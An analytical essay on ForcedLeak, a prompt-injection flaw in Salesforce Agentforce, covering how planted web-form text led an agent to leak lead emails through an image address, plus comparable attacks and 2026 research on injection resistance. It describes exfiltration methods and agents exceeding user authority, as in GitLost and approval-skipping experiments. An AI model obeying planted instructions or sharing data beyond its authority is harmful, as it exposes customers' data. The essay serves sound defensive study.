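# What ForcedLeak shows about AI agent security, according to Sasi Levi and Noma Security

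## How the ForcedLeak attack worked

ForcedLeak is a chain of security flaws in Agentforce, a platform that the software company Salesforce offers its customers for building AI agents. Sasi Levi, security research lead at the Israeli company Noma Security, and the company's research group, Noma Labs, reported the flaws to Salesforce in July 2025. They published them that September, after Salesforce had blocked the attack. An attacker with no Salesforce account could fill in a company's public web form, wait for an employee to ask an agent about the entry, and then receive records from the company's customer database on their own server.

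Noma concluded from the case that agents have a larger attack surface than chatbots, with more points where an attacker can put something in or get something out, and that they mix the data they read with the instructions they should follow. It said organisations need to keep a central inventory of their agents, apply controls while the agents run, and clean untrusted input.

Levi moved from software development to security research and, according to CTech's interview *Noma*, reached the global top ten in PayPal's and Google's bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Noma was founded in 2023, has about 150 employees and sells software for securing AI agents, so it stood to gain from the lessons it drew. The attack is better supported than the lessons, since Salesforce acknowledged the report and changed its product.

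### The database, the agent and the form

Salesforce is best known for its customer relationship management (CRM) database, where a company keeps its customers' contact details, deals in progress and correspondence. A "lead" is the record of a possible customer. Many leads come in through Web-to-Lead, a feature that produces a form for a company's website or trade show stand. Whatever a visitor types into the form goes straight into the database as a new lead. Visitors don't log in, because the form is meant for strangers.

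In an AI agent, a language model chooses and carries out steps, such as querying a database or sending an email, using tools its builders have given it. Companies use Agentforce agents in sales, marketing and commerce to complete multi-step tasks "without constant human intervention", according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. An employee types a request in ordinary language, the agent looks up the records it needs, and its reply appears in the Salesforce web page.

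To do this, the model has to read the records, including the parts that strangers wrote. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker plants instructions for the model to follow. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the AI system. In an indirect one, the attacker places them in data that the model will later read while serving a legitimate user. ForcedLeak was indirect. The attacker had no access to the agent and didn't need it, because an employee would have the agent read the planted text.

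To steal data, the ForcedLeak attack had to get the agent to follow planted instructions and also exfiltrate the data, meaning move it out of the system to a place the attacker controlled. If the agent had only looked up confidential records and shown them to an employee who was already allowed to see them, no data would have been lost.

### Four phases of preparation

Noma Labs (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, divided its work into four phases. It began by asking an Agentforce agent what colour red and yellow make, and the agent answered "Orange". Because the question was unrelated to sales, Noma took the answer as a sign that nothing confined the agent to its job. This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence, because Noma later extracted ordinary sales data, and an agent that refused questions about colours might still have looked up a list of leads.

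Next, Noma looked for a field in the Web-to-Lead form that could hold its text. First name and company each allowed 40 characters, last name and email each allowed 80, and Description allowed 42,000. The instructions Noma eventually planted were only about 400 characters long, around one per cent of the Description limit. They would have fit in a much shorter Description field, but not in a name field.

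In the third phase, Noma wrote the employee's request, since planted text does nothing until an agent reads it. The employee asks the agent to check the lead with a given name, respond to that person's questions, and draft an email to them with the results. Noma calls this a standard business request, and a salesperson might plausibly send it. But the wording also helps the attack, because it tells the agent to answer whatever the lead has asked. That matters when judging how far the agent misplaced its trust. Noma does not report how the attack fared with other wordings, such as a request for a one-line summary of the lead.

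The last phase, which Noma considered essential, was getting the data out. Agentforce replies appear in a web page, which can contain images. To show an image, a browser sends a request to the image's address, which can have extra text at its end. Whoever runs the server at that address can read the text, whether or not the server returns an image. So if an agent writes confidential data into an image address, the employee's browser sends the data to that server when it displays the reply. Attackers had used this trick before. The programmer Simon Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, his short post on the case, called it a "classic" bug of this type.

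As a defence, Salesforce used a Content Security Policy (CSP), a web page's set of rules on which domains a browser may load images and other resources from. It works as an allowlist, so the browser blocks any domain that isn't listed. Noma published the rule for images, which had 22 entries, most of them domains belonging to Salesforce or its subsidiary Slack. One entry was my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration Salesforce had let lapse. Noma bought the domain for $5. Because the policy still listed it, browsers would now load images from a server that Noma controlled.

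A customer who carefully reviewed its list of trusted URLs would probably not have found the expired domain. Administrators can add domains to the policy on a settings page, but according to Salesforce's documentation, *Manage Trusted URLs*, Salesforce also adds and updates addresses in each rule that do not appear in the customer's list. The expired domain looks like one of those addresses.

Noma is right that exfiltration "would have been impossible" without getting past the CSP, but the $5 domain may not have been the only way to do so. The same rule allowed every address under amazonaws.com, where any customer of Amazon's cloud service can host files. In *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, a guide to the later version of the product, the security vendor PromptArmor warns administrators against wildcard entries like this one, which cover sites where strangers can post content.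 Noma doesn't describe any attempt to use an Amazon address, so whether that would have worked is unknown.

### One lead, from the form to Noma's server

Noma ran the attack in a Salesforce environment where it had enabled Web-to-Lead. Someone playing the attacker filled in the form as a test lead named Alice Bob and put the instructions in the Description field. Salesforce saved the entry as it would any other. The text did nothing at this stage, and could have sat there for weeks. Noma emphasizes this delay because the form may have been submitted long before anything happens, so nobody has a reason to connect the two.

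Then someone playing the employee sent the request from the third phase. The agent fetched the record for Alice Bob and read the Description, where it found what looked like a customer's numbered questions. There were four items:

- The first asked how many leads the company had.
- The second was the colour question again, which was harmless and probably served to show whether the agent was working through the list.
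- The third asked for the email addresses of the leads, in a form that would fit into a web address.
- The fourth asked the agent to end its reply with an image from the domain Noma had bought, and to insert the email addresses into the image's address.

The agent followed the instructions in the text. It queried the CRM with its own permissions, which covered other people's records as well as Alice Bob's, and wrote a reply that ended with the image. When the page displayed the reply, the browser checked the image's domain against the CSP, found it on the list and sent the request. The request carried the email addresses to a server that Noma had set up on Amazon Lightsail, a cheap hosting service, to log every incoming request and extract the data.

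Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* explains that in this last step, the agent put the data inside the web address for an image. The image was only a pretext, so a filter that inspected picture files for hidden content would have found nothing. Some accounts blur this step, including one by The Hacker News, a security news site, which describes the data as leaving in the form of a PNG image.

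The employee did nothing careless. The attack involved no suspicious link or request for a password, and the agent's request went to a domain with Salesforce's name in it. But the attacker had to wait for someone to ask the agent about that lead, in words that led it to act on the Description field.

Noma demonstrated the theft of email addresses, but says an attacker could have taken much more, including sales pipeline data, internal communications and years of customer history. That seems a fair extrapolation wherever the agent had permission to read such records, since the attacker could have used the third item in the instructions to ask for other data. Noma also says that attackers could have altered CRM records or moved on into connected business systems. It describes no test of either, and both would have required the agent to do more than look up records and write a reply.

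### Disclosure and repair

*Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) gives the full timeline. Noma reported the flaws on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July. On 8 September, Salesforce began enforcing its Trusted URLs control for Agentforce and Einstein AI, its other generative AI service. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

In between, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record that on 14 and 25 August the company began requiring a person's confirmation before Agentforce agents took certain actions, such as updating a contact, cancelling an order or resetting a password. Salesforce gave prompt injection in general as the reason and did not mention Noma's report in the entries. The listed actions all change something, whereas ForcedLeak only read records and displayed an image, so these confirmations would not have interrupted it.

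Salesforce fixed ForcedLeak in two ways. It regained control of the expired domain, which closed the route Noma had used, and it enforced Trusted URLs, a broader measure. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, an administrator must now approve any external address before an agent can produce or call it. Salesforce's own standard addresses are approved by default. Salesforce removes any unapproved address from a reply and, according to PromptArmor, replaces it with a placeholder before the page displays the reply, so the browser has no image address to send a request to.

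Trusted URLs goes further than the old CSP rule for images, which limited where the browser could fetch them from. It removes any address not on its list from the agent's output, so it also catches links that an employee might click. Companies whose agents linked to outside documentation or feedback forms had to add those domains to the list or lose the links. A listed domain is trusted throughout the company's Salesforce system, not just in its agents' output.

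Trusted URLs does not stop an agent from obeying planted text. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce described the control as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that researchers at the security company Zenity later found a way around it, and that Salesforce fixed the flaw in August 2026.

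In a public statement, Salesforce said it had released patches that "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs", and called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". It declined to tell The Register, a technology news site, whether anyone had abused the flaw before the fix. Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for unusual instructions or formatting. That was sensible advice, since the patches did not remove any text that attackers had already planted in the database.

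### The severity score

Noma rated ForcedLeak's severity at 9.4 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard method that combines ratings of how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage follows. *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (Çelebi, 2025) attributes the score to Noma. Hackread reports that Noma first rated the flaw 9.1 and later raised it to 9.4. Both scores fall in the critical range, which starts at 9.0.

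ForcedLeak has no CVE, the identifier given to each flaw in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Salesforce's advisories from that summer list CVEs for flaws in Tableau, its data analysis product, but have no entry for ForcedLeak. EchoLeak, a similar attack on a Microsoft assistant earlier in 2025, received a CVE.

The CVSS score of 9.4 is Noma's own estimate, and it is hard to check because Noma's report doesn't give the individual ratings behind it. The attack deserves a high rating for ease, since a stranger can start it from a public form without an account. The rating for damage is more debatable, because CVSS also counts harm from altering data or disrupting a system, and Noma's test read email addresses but changed no records.

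## Do agents expose more to attack than chatbots?

Levi told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak shows that AI agents have a "fundamentally different and expanded attack surface" compared with systems that only answer prompts. ForcedLeak is good evidence that an agent's attack surface is larger than a plain chatbot's, but poor evidence that it is fundamentally different, because earlier in 2025 another company reported much the same attack on a product it described as a chatbot.

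### A larger surface

Noma Labs wrote that an agent's attack surface extends "well beyond simple input prompts" to its knowledge bases, the tools it can run, its internal memory, and any autonomous components it can reach. ForcedLeak involved the first two, with the customer database as the knowledge base and the agent's ability to query it as the tool. Noma doesn't describe planting anything in an agent's memory or passing instructions to another agent.

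With a plain chatbot, a person types a question and the model answers from its training. An outsider has nowhere to put text for the model to read, and the only private data within reach is whatever the person has typed. In ForcedLeak, the outsider could write in a public form, the text was stored in a record, and a query tool could fetch other people's data. Noma is clearly right that agents expose more than chatbots, though this is nearly true by definition, since connecting a model to a database exposes it to whatever strangers can write there and adds stored data they might want.

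Some chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question. If strangers can get a document or an email into the collection, they can get text in front of the model. If the reply appears in a page that displays images, data can leak the way it did in ForcedLeak. According to Zenity, Johann Rehberger demonstrated this kind of theft against Microsoft's Bing in June 2023, more than two years before ForcedLeak. Zenity calls Bing an agent and others call it a chatbot, so even security researchers don't agree on the line between the two.

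The query tool does increase exposure, because it lets the attacker choose which data to take. If a system searches only once, for material relevant to the user's question, an attacker can take only what that search returned. In ForcedLeak, the employee asked about one lead, and the agent also fetched the email addresses of others. Zenity took this further in 2026 with SalesBleed, an attack on Agentforce through the same web form. As Poireault reports, Zenity used its planted text to request company names and deal sizes, and could have requested anything else the agent's query tool could reach.

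### EchoLeak, a similar attack on a chatbot

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) calls Copilot a "RAG-based chatbot". To answer an employee's question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats. It had less power to act than many agents do. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, notes that Copilot couldn't send emails on its own.

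The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions worded as if meant for the employee. Later the employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions and writes the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image in its reply. The employee's browser then requests the image, which sends the data out. Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on many workplace topics so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions.

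| Stage | ForcedLeak | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A public web form that saves a stranger's text in the customer database | An email from any sender |
| Trigger | An employee asks the agent to deal with that lead | An employee asks a question that leads Copilot's search to the email |
| Data reached | Whatever the agent has permission to query in the customer database | Whatever Copilot has already gathered, including chat history, emails and files |
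| Way out | An image address on an expired domain that the page still trusted | An image address at a trusted Microsoft Teams service, which passed the request on to the attacker |
| Fix | Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing Trusted URLs in September 2025 | Microsoft changed its own servers in May 2025, and customers had to do nothing |

ForcedLeak and EchoLeak were very similar, but the chatbot was not safer in every way. ForcedLeak only affected companies that had switched on Web-to-Lead, whereas EchoLeak arrived by email, which almost anyone can send to an employee. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no setting or user behaviour could have prevented EchoLeak.

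The attack on Copilot also had to get past more defences. Microsoft used a classifier to catch planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links from replies, and a Content Security Policy like the one in Salesforce. Aim Labs got past all three with ordinary-sounding wording, a link format that the filter missed, and a trusted service that would fetch outside addresses. Noma describes having to get past only Salesforce's Content Security Policy.

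The agent exposed more data to attack than Copilot did. ForcedLeak's attacker could run new queries on the database, while EchoLeak's attacker could only take what Copilot had gathered for the employee. The difference is one of degree, though, because Copilot could gather private emails and files that a sales database might not hold.

Severity scores don't help to rank ForcedLeak and EchoLeak. Noma gave ForcedLeak 9.4 out of 10, slightly above the 9.3 that BeyondMachines reports Microsoft gave EchoLeak. The US government's National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak only 7.5, which is high but not critical. Since two scores for the same flaw differ by almost two points, a gap of 0.1 is little evidence that ForcedLeak is more severe.

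### Is the surface new in kind?

In its report, Noma described ForcedLeak as "an entirely new attack surface". Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, disagreed in a statement to The Hacker News. He called it "a subset of these same EchoLeak primitives", meaning the basic techniques that make up the EchoLeak attack, and predicted more cases in other popular agents. Willison classified it as a "classic" bug.

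Ravia had a stake in the argument because Aim sold guardrails for AI systems and, a few months earlier, had called EchoLeak the first zero-click attack of its kind, meaning that the victim didn't have to click on anything. Aim Labs also coined the term "LLM scope violation" for EchoLeak. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title as Ravia's report, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen "in a dozen different products".

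Willison is right about the overall design. Both attacks need what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, text from a stranger and a way to send that data out. Ravia is right about the techniques, because both attacks plant instructions where a model will retrieve them, put the stolen data in an image address, and exploit a gap in a list of trusted domains. But "subset" is a little too strong, because it leaves out the new database queries that ForcedLeak's planted text triggered.

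Noma correctly describes where the attack happened. The technique was old, but Agentforce made it a new problem for Salesforce administrators. Before a company used Agentforce, text in a lead's Description field had no effect until a person read it. Afterwards, the same text could direct a program with access to the whole customer database.

InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) offers a better argument for a difference in kind than the one Noma made from ForcedLeak. It points out that in traditional software, code enforces trust boundaries, which separate what a system should obey from what it should only treat as data. In an agent, the model's behaviour partly enforces them. A permission check in code gives the same answer however a request is worded, while a model may refuse a request in one wording and carry it out in another.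 Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* makes a related argument, that attackers once had to run code on a system to make it do something, and can now use plain data.

Both arguments are persuasive as comparisons between AI systems and older software, but Levi was comparing agents with chatbots. EchoLeak shows that a chatbot with document search already has this weakness. The weakness arose when developers gave language models private data and strangers' text to read together. Tools then increased the damage an attacker could do.

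### What Noma demonstrated and what it inferred

Noma demonstrated only the theft of email addresses, but its wording about wider harm gets firmer as the report goes on. The summary mentions "potential lateral movement" into connected systems, while the closing section says attackers "can manipulate CRM records" and "establish persistent access".

The inference that attackers could have taken other kinds of sales data has held up well, since SalesBleed later reached some of it.

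An attacker could plausibly have altered some customers' records. Salesforce introduced confirmations in August 2025, which suggests that some agents had been able to change records without them. But a model that answers a list of questions from a lead might still refuse to reset a password.

The case for persistent access is weaker. A planted lead would stay in the database until someone deleted it, and could leak data again whenever an employee asked about it, as long as the route for sending data out stayed open. But security researchers usually reserve the term for a foothold that attackers can return to when they like, and Noma doesn't explain how ForcedLeak would have provided one. On movement into other systems, Noma only points to Salesforce's many integrations.

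ForcedLeak didn't test tools that change records or operate other systems, and those tools most clearly separate an agent from a chatbot that searches documents. This leaves a gap in the argument that agents have a larger attack surface.

### Later attacks on Docker, Google and GitHub

Noma's later research fills part of that gap. The first case, DockerDash, concerned Ask Gordon, the AI assistant for Docker, which developers use to package and run software. Docker's packages, called images, carry descriptive labels. Levi told The Hacker News (2026) that an attacker could put instructions in a single label. Ask Gordon would read them and pass them to a gateway that connects it to tools, and the tools would carry them out.

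The harm an attacker could do depended on the assistant's tools. According to SecurityWeek, the assistant in Docker's desktop application couldn't run commands, so an attacker could only steal data there, while the wider flaw also let an attacker execute code. This is the closest Noma's work comes to a controlled comparison, and it supports the claim that tools enlarge the attack surface. Docker fixed both problems in November 2025. Ask Gordon now requires explicit confirmation before it runs a tool.

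GeminiJack, which Noma published in December 2025, looks much more like EchoLeak. It affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for large organisations. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* describes how an attacker could plant instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. When an employee ran an ordinary search that picked up the planted text, Gemini would look through the employee's emails, calendar and documents for what the attacker wanted and put the results in an image address. Levi told TechNadu that Noma had extracted "lengthy emails" this way.

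GeminiJack shows that the weakness was not limited to Salesforce. It is weaker evidence that agents are a separate case from chatbots, since the attack began with a search feature and sent data out the same way as the 2023 attack on Bing. Levi called it "a classic example of an indirect prompt injection attack", which is close to what Willison had said about ForcedLeak. Google had fixed the flaw by November 2025 without disclosing how.

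Of the three, *GitLost*, from July 2026, best supports Levi's original claim. GitHub is a service where programmers keep code in public or private repositories, and its Agentic Workflows let an AI agent respond to events there. In *GitLost*, Levi describes opening an issue (a public request attached to a repository) that appeared to come from a sales executive. GitHub's automation assigned the issue, which triggered the agent. The agent then copied a README, the file that introduces a project, from a private repository and posted it as a public comment.

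An automated event triggered the agent, which then published the data with its own comment tool, so the attack didn't need a user to ask a question or a browser to load an image. A chatbot that waits for questions and can only reply to the person asking could not have leaked the file this way. PipeLeak, another 2026 attack on Agentforce, similarly sent data out through the agent's own email tool.

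GitLost also depended on permissions that GitHub's customers choose themselves. Noma ran the test on its own repositories, with a workflow that could read private repositories and post in public. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to both the broad permissions and a guardrail that Noma got around by adding one word. GitHub's guidance already advised customers to give agents as few permissions as possible. The agent would have had no private file to publish if it had only had access to the public repository.

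Other work suggests that such permissions are not unusual. *GitInject* (2026), a paper on AI agents in software development, describes agents that read text from anonymous users while holding a token for the repository. They can run commands on the machine that does the work, and some can start further automated workflows. This is relevant to the "autonomous components" in Noma's list. The remaining item in the list is memory. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) includes poisoned memory among four ways research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

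These cases show that the weakness is widespread, but not what share of products have it. Security companies publish the attacks that work, and Noma doesn't say how many products it tested without success.

Attackers can exploit some of the added exposure without tricking the model. In September 2026 Noma described "Workflow Identity Hijacking", in which an outsider can get internal data from an AI workflow without prompt injection (Ahmed, 2026, *AI Workflow Flaw Could Let Attackers Access Sensitive Data by Simply Asking*). Morey Haber, chief security advisor at the security company BeyondTrust, told Security Magazine that the model does what a stranger tells it, while the workflow uses someone else's identity to carry out the request. Haber blamed shared accounts and fixed access keys, and said that companies had solved the same problem for human users years ago.

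## Can a model tell data from instructions?

Noma's second lesson was that agents mix the data they read with the instructions they should follow. Research from 2026 supports this, though the best models now ignore most planted instructions and only persistent attackers still get some past them. ForcedLeak also raises a harder problem, because the employee had told the agent to answer the stranger's questions. The agent could not have decided everything it should do just by knowing which text came from the stranger.

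### The argument in steps

Noma doesn't set out its reasoning formally, but it amounts to this:

1. The agent reads the employee's request and the outsider's text in one context, meaning the text a model has in front of it when it writes a reply.
2. The model can't reliably tell which of them to obey.
3. The agent can reach company data that the outsider can't.
4. So an outsider who gets text in front of the agent can borrow its access.

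The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The agent does read strangers' text and can query the database, so the argument depends on the claim about the model. Noma wrote that the model "lacked the ability to distinguish" legitimate data from malicious instructions. Its evidence was a successful attack on one product, which shows that the model can fail but not how often. Noma gives neither the model's name nor the number of attempts.

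Noma calls the problem "trust boundary confusion", a phrase that covers two mistakes. A company can put the boundary in the wrong place, by trusting everything in its own database when anyone on the web can write in the Description field. Or the company can draw the boundary correctly and the model can still follow instructions in the untrusted data. Noma describes both, since it also writes of instructions hidden in "trusted data sources". A company can fix the first mistake by working out which fields outsiders can fill in, but it can do much less about the model.

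### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison made the claim about models long before ForcedLeak. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) discusses an example in which someone asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text, and the model followed an instruction in the text instead. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection.

SQL is a language for querying databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor types in a form, such as a username. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database may run it, and could delete a whole table. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text only as a value.

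Willison hoped for a language model with separate inputs for instructions and data. One version of GPT-3 already had these, but it still followed instructions in the data. By April 2023, Willison thought the fix might be impossible with the current design of language models, which receive a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Willison repeated the point in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), six weeks before Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce.

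In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a warning about the comparison with SQL injection, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C agrees that both attacks get data treated as instructions. But a database handles commands and stored values differently, so engineers can enforce the distinction. A language model predicts what comes next from all the text so far, so "there is only ever 'next token'". David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and worries that developers who know SQL injection will expect it to be. Willison had reached much the same view by 2023, so they differ mainly on whether the comparison misleads people.

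David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. This describes ForcedLeak better than the SQL comparison does, because it includes the attacker's use of the agent's access. It also suggests that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads, a rule David C takes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an agent that had opened Alice Bob's lead could no longer have looked up anyone else's.

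### Do labels help?

A model that reads data and instructions in a single sequence could in principle learn to tell them apart by labels. Developers add labels to mark which text comes from the user and which from a tool, such as a database query. They also train models to give the user's text more authority.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models tell data from instructions. They put identical passages of web text under different labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same each time, the probe could only learn the effect of the label. They then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. In four open models, the probe still gave a 76 to 88 per cent probability that the text came from a user, which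 showed that the models identified the source mostly by how the text sounded.

This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. The team made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file while it summarised a web page. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts where the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and in 70 per cent where it registered most strongly. In a separate experiment, the team reworded planted text to remove the style it imitated but kept its argument. The success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent, which is good evidence that style was a cause. But the team probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish sources better.

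More noticeable labels seem to help only a little. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) covers attacks that alter the user's task instead of replacing it. Marking outside text as data reduced their success rate from 23.2 to 22.1 per cent on the model DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1 to 8.1 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It made no real difference on Kimi K2.5.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's 2025 post starts from the confused model and asks when an attacker can use it to steal data. The answer is when one agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, as in ForcedLeak:

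- **Access to private data:** the agent could query the customer database.
- **Exposure to untrusted content:** the web form put a stranger's text in a record that the agent would read.
- **External communication:** the agent's reply could make the employee's browser contact an outside server.

Noma and Willison agree that models confuse data with instructions, but Noma puts more weight on that confusion and Willison on the combination of capabilities around the model. Noma's own findings give Willison's view a lot of support. Of the four weaknesses Noma lists behind the attack, only the loose limits on what the agent would answer concern the model's behaviour. The others are unfiltered form fields, the expired domain and predictable requests from employees. Salesforce's fix also fits Willison's account, since it blocked the route for sending data out but left the model as easy to confuse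 as before. Willison says vendors had fixed almost all of more than a dozen earlier cases in the same way. But an attacker can still find another route, as happened later with PipeLeak.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which planted text makes an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The user misses the message, but no data leaves the system. Willison's diagnosis is the better guide to preventing a theft like ForcedLeak, but Noma's covers more kinds of harm.

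### What the employee had authorised

Noma treats the planted text as data that the agent should not have obeyed. But the employee had asked the agent to draft an email answering the lead's questions, so the agent had to follow the lead's text to some extent to do the task.

The colour question was harmless. The question about the number of leads was borderline, since a company might not want to tell a stranger how many potential customers it has. Still, the employee was presumably allowed to see the figure and could have deleted it from the draft. The request for other leads' email addresses was the first that clearly exceeded the employee's authority. A new sales assistant told to answer a customer's questions would not take that instruction as permission to share other customers' details.

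The image request wasn't a question, and it bypassed the check that the employee's wording had provided. The image sent the data out as soon as the reply appeared, whereas a draft would have waited for someone to read and send it.

If the model had separated data from instructions perfectly and identified all four items as coming from Alice Bob, it could have ignored the image request, because the employee hadn't told it to follow the lead's formatting instructions. That would have stopped the theft as Noma carried it out. But the agent would still have had to decide what to do about the email addresses. It couldn't do what the employee asked without acting on some of the lead's text, and if it answered the questions, it would have to judge which answers a stranger should get.

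In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that this problem is general. They use a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, in which the acceptability of a flow of information depends on its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the authority for sharing it. By this standard, the request for email addresses was wrong, whether Alice Bob phrased it as a question or an order, because the addresses belonged to other people and would go to a stranger.

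One of their experiments closely resembles Noma's case. In 100 scenarios, an assistant received an email from a colleague with two requests, one that its user had authorised and one to contact an outsider without approval. The emails contained no trickery. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user also said that outside communication needed approval, GPT-5.2 still contacted the outsider in 12 per cent, and the other models never did. Permission for one request carried over to another, which may also have happened in ForcedLeak.

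Training a model to resist planted instructions doesn't necessarily teach it the limits of its authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of a Llama model on emails that invited a reply, although the user had authorised only tasks such as summarising. The ordinary version replied to about half of the emails, while the version trained against prompt injection replied to more than 85 per cent.

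Their title is based on an argument about claims that an agent can't check. Suppose an email says that a manager has approved a payment. If a true claim and a false one look identical to the agent, it must treat them alike, so it will either carry out some attacks or block some legitimate requests. The argument is sound if such pairs exist, but they acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that such pairs always exist. An agent can also reduce the problem by asking the user or checking records. ForcedLeak wasn't such a case, since it is hard to think of any fact about Alice Bob that would have justified sending every lead's email address to a stranger.

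### Do newer models resist better?

Dziemian and colleagues report the broadest test with human attackers, a public competition with 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To succeed, an attacker generally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep its final reply from revealing this. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

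These rates don't estimate how often real attacks work, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would usually find that information harder to get. A model with a low rate per attempt can also be vulnerable in many scenarios. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

A model's general ability is a poor predictor of its resistance. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on long computer tasks and found an average success rate of 19.6 per cent. The rates were only weakly related to the models' scores on a general knowledge test. The average is a poor measure of the best current models because it includes small and old ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

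Later models have improved, though unevenly. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for attackers who get 15 attempts. These attackers succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against its successor, Opus 5. The success rate against OpenAI's models barely changed, from 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier thinks that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

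Rankings also depend on the test. In Anthropic's figures, GPT-5.6 Luna was more than twice as vulnerable as Sol. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Luna did slightly better in OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, failing on 2.94 per cent of them against Sol's 3.77 per cent. Sol failed on only about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, so its main weakness was indirect attacks, the kind used in ForcedLeak.

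The most direct test of Noma's claim about models came from Google DeepMind in November 2026. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested models with planted text that asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. The test measured whether a model took account of an instruction's source, since it couldn't pass by recognising that an action was dangerous. The attacker was a team of AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 10, and three open-weight models did so in one each.

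Google DeepMind had switched off the defences that normally surround its models, so these results are for the models alone. The results also depended on the attacking model, and attackers can use better models as they become available. Gemini 4 Argon resisted three weaker attacking models in every scenario, with each limited to 150 attempts, but resisted attacks from Argon itself in only 87 scenarios under the same limit.

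The attacking agents learned from the result of each attempt. Someone filling in a company's web form wouldn't normally see how its agent responded, which makes such trial and error harder. But an attacker with access to Agentforce could first test attacks in their own Salesforce environment, as Noma did.

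## Would inventories, guardrails and sanitization have stopped it?

In its third lesson, Noma Labs told companies to sanitize every field that outsiders can fill in and to screen it for prompt injection. It also recommended a central inventory of agents, runtime controls, and security governance, which includes isolating agents that handle outside data such as Web-to-Lead entries. An inventory would not have blocked any of ForcedLeak. Sanitization would probably have stopped the text Noma planted, but not a reworded version. Some runtime controls would have prevented the theft, while others could easily have missed it.

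### Inventories

An agent inventory is a central record of an organisation's agents, the data they read, the tools they call and the systems they connect to. Noma recommends adding an "AI Bill of Materials", which tracks where an AI system's data comes from and which tools it uses. Noma argues that such records let a company quickly work out how much damage a compromised agent could do.

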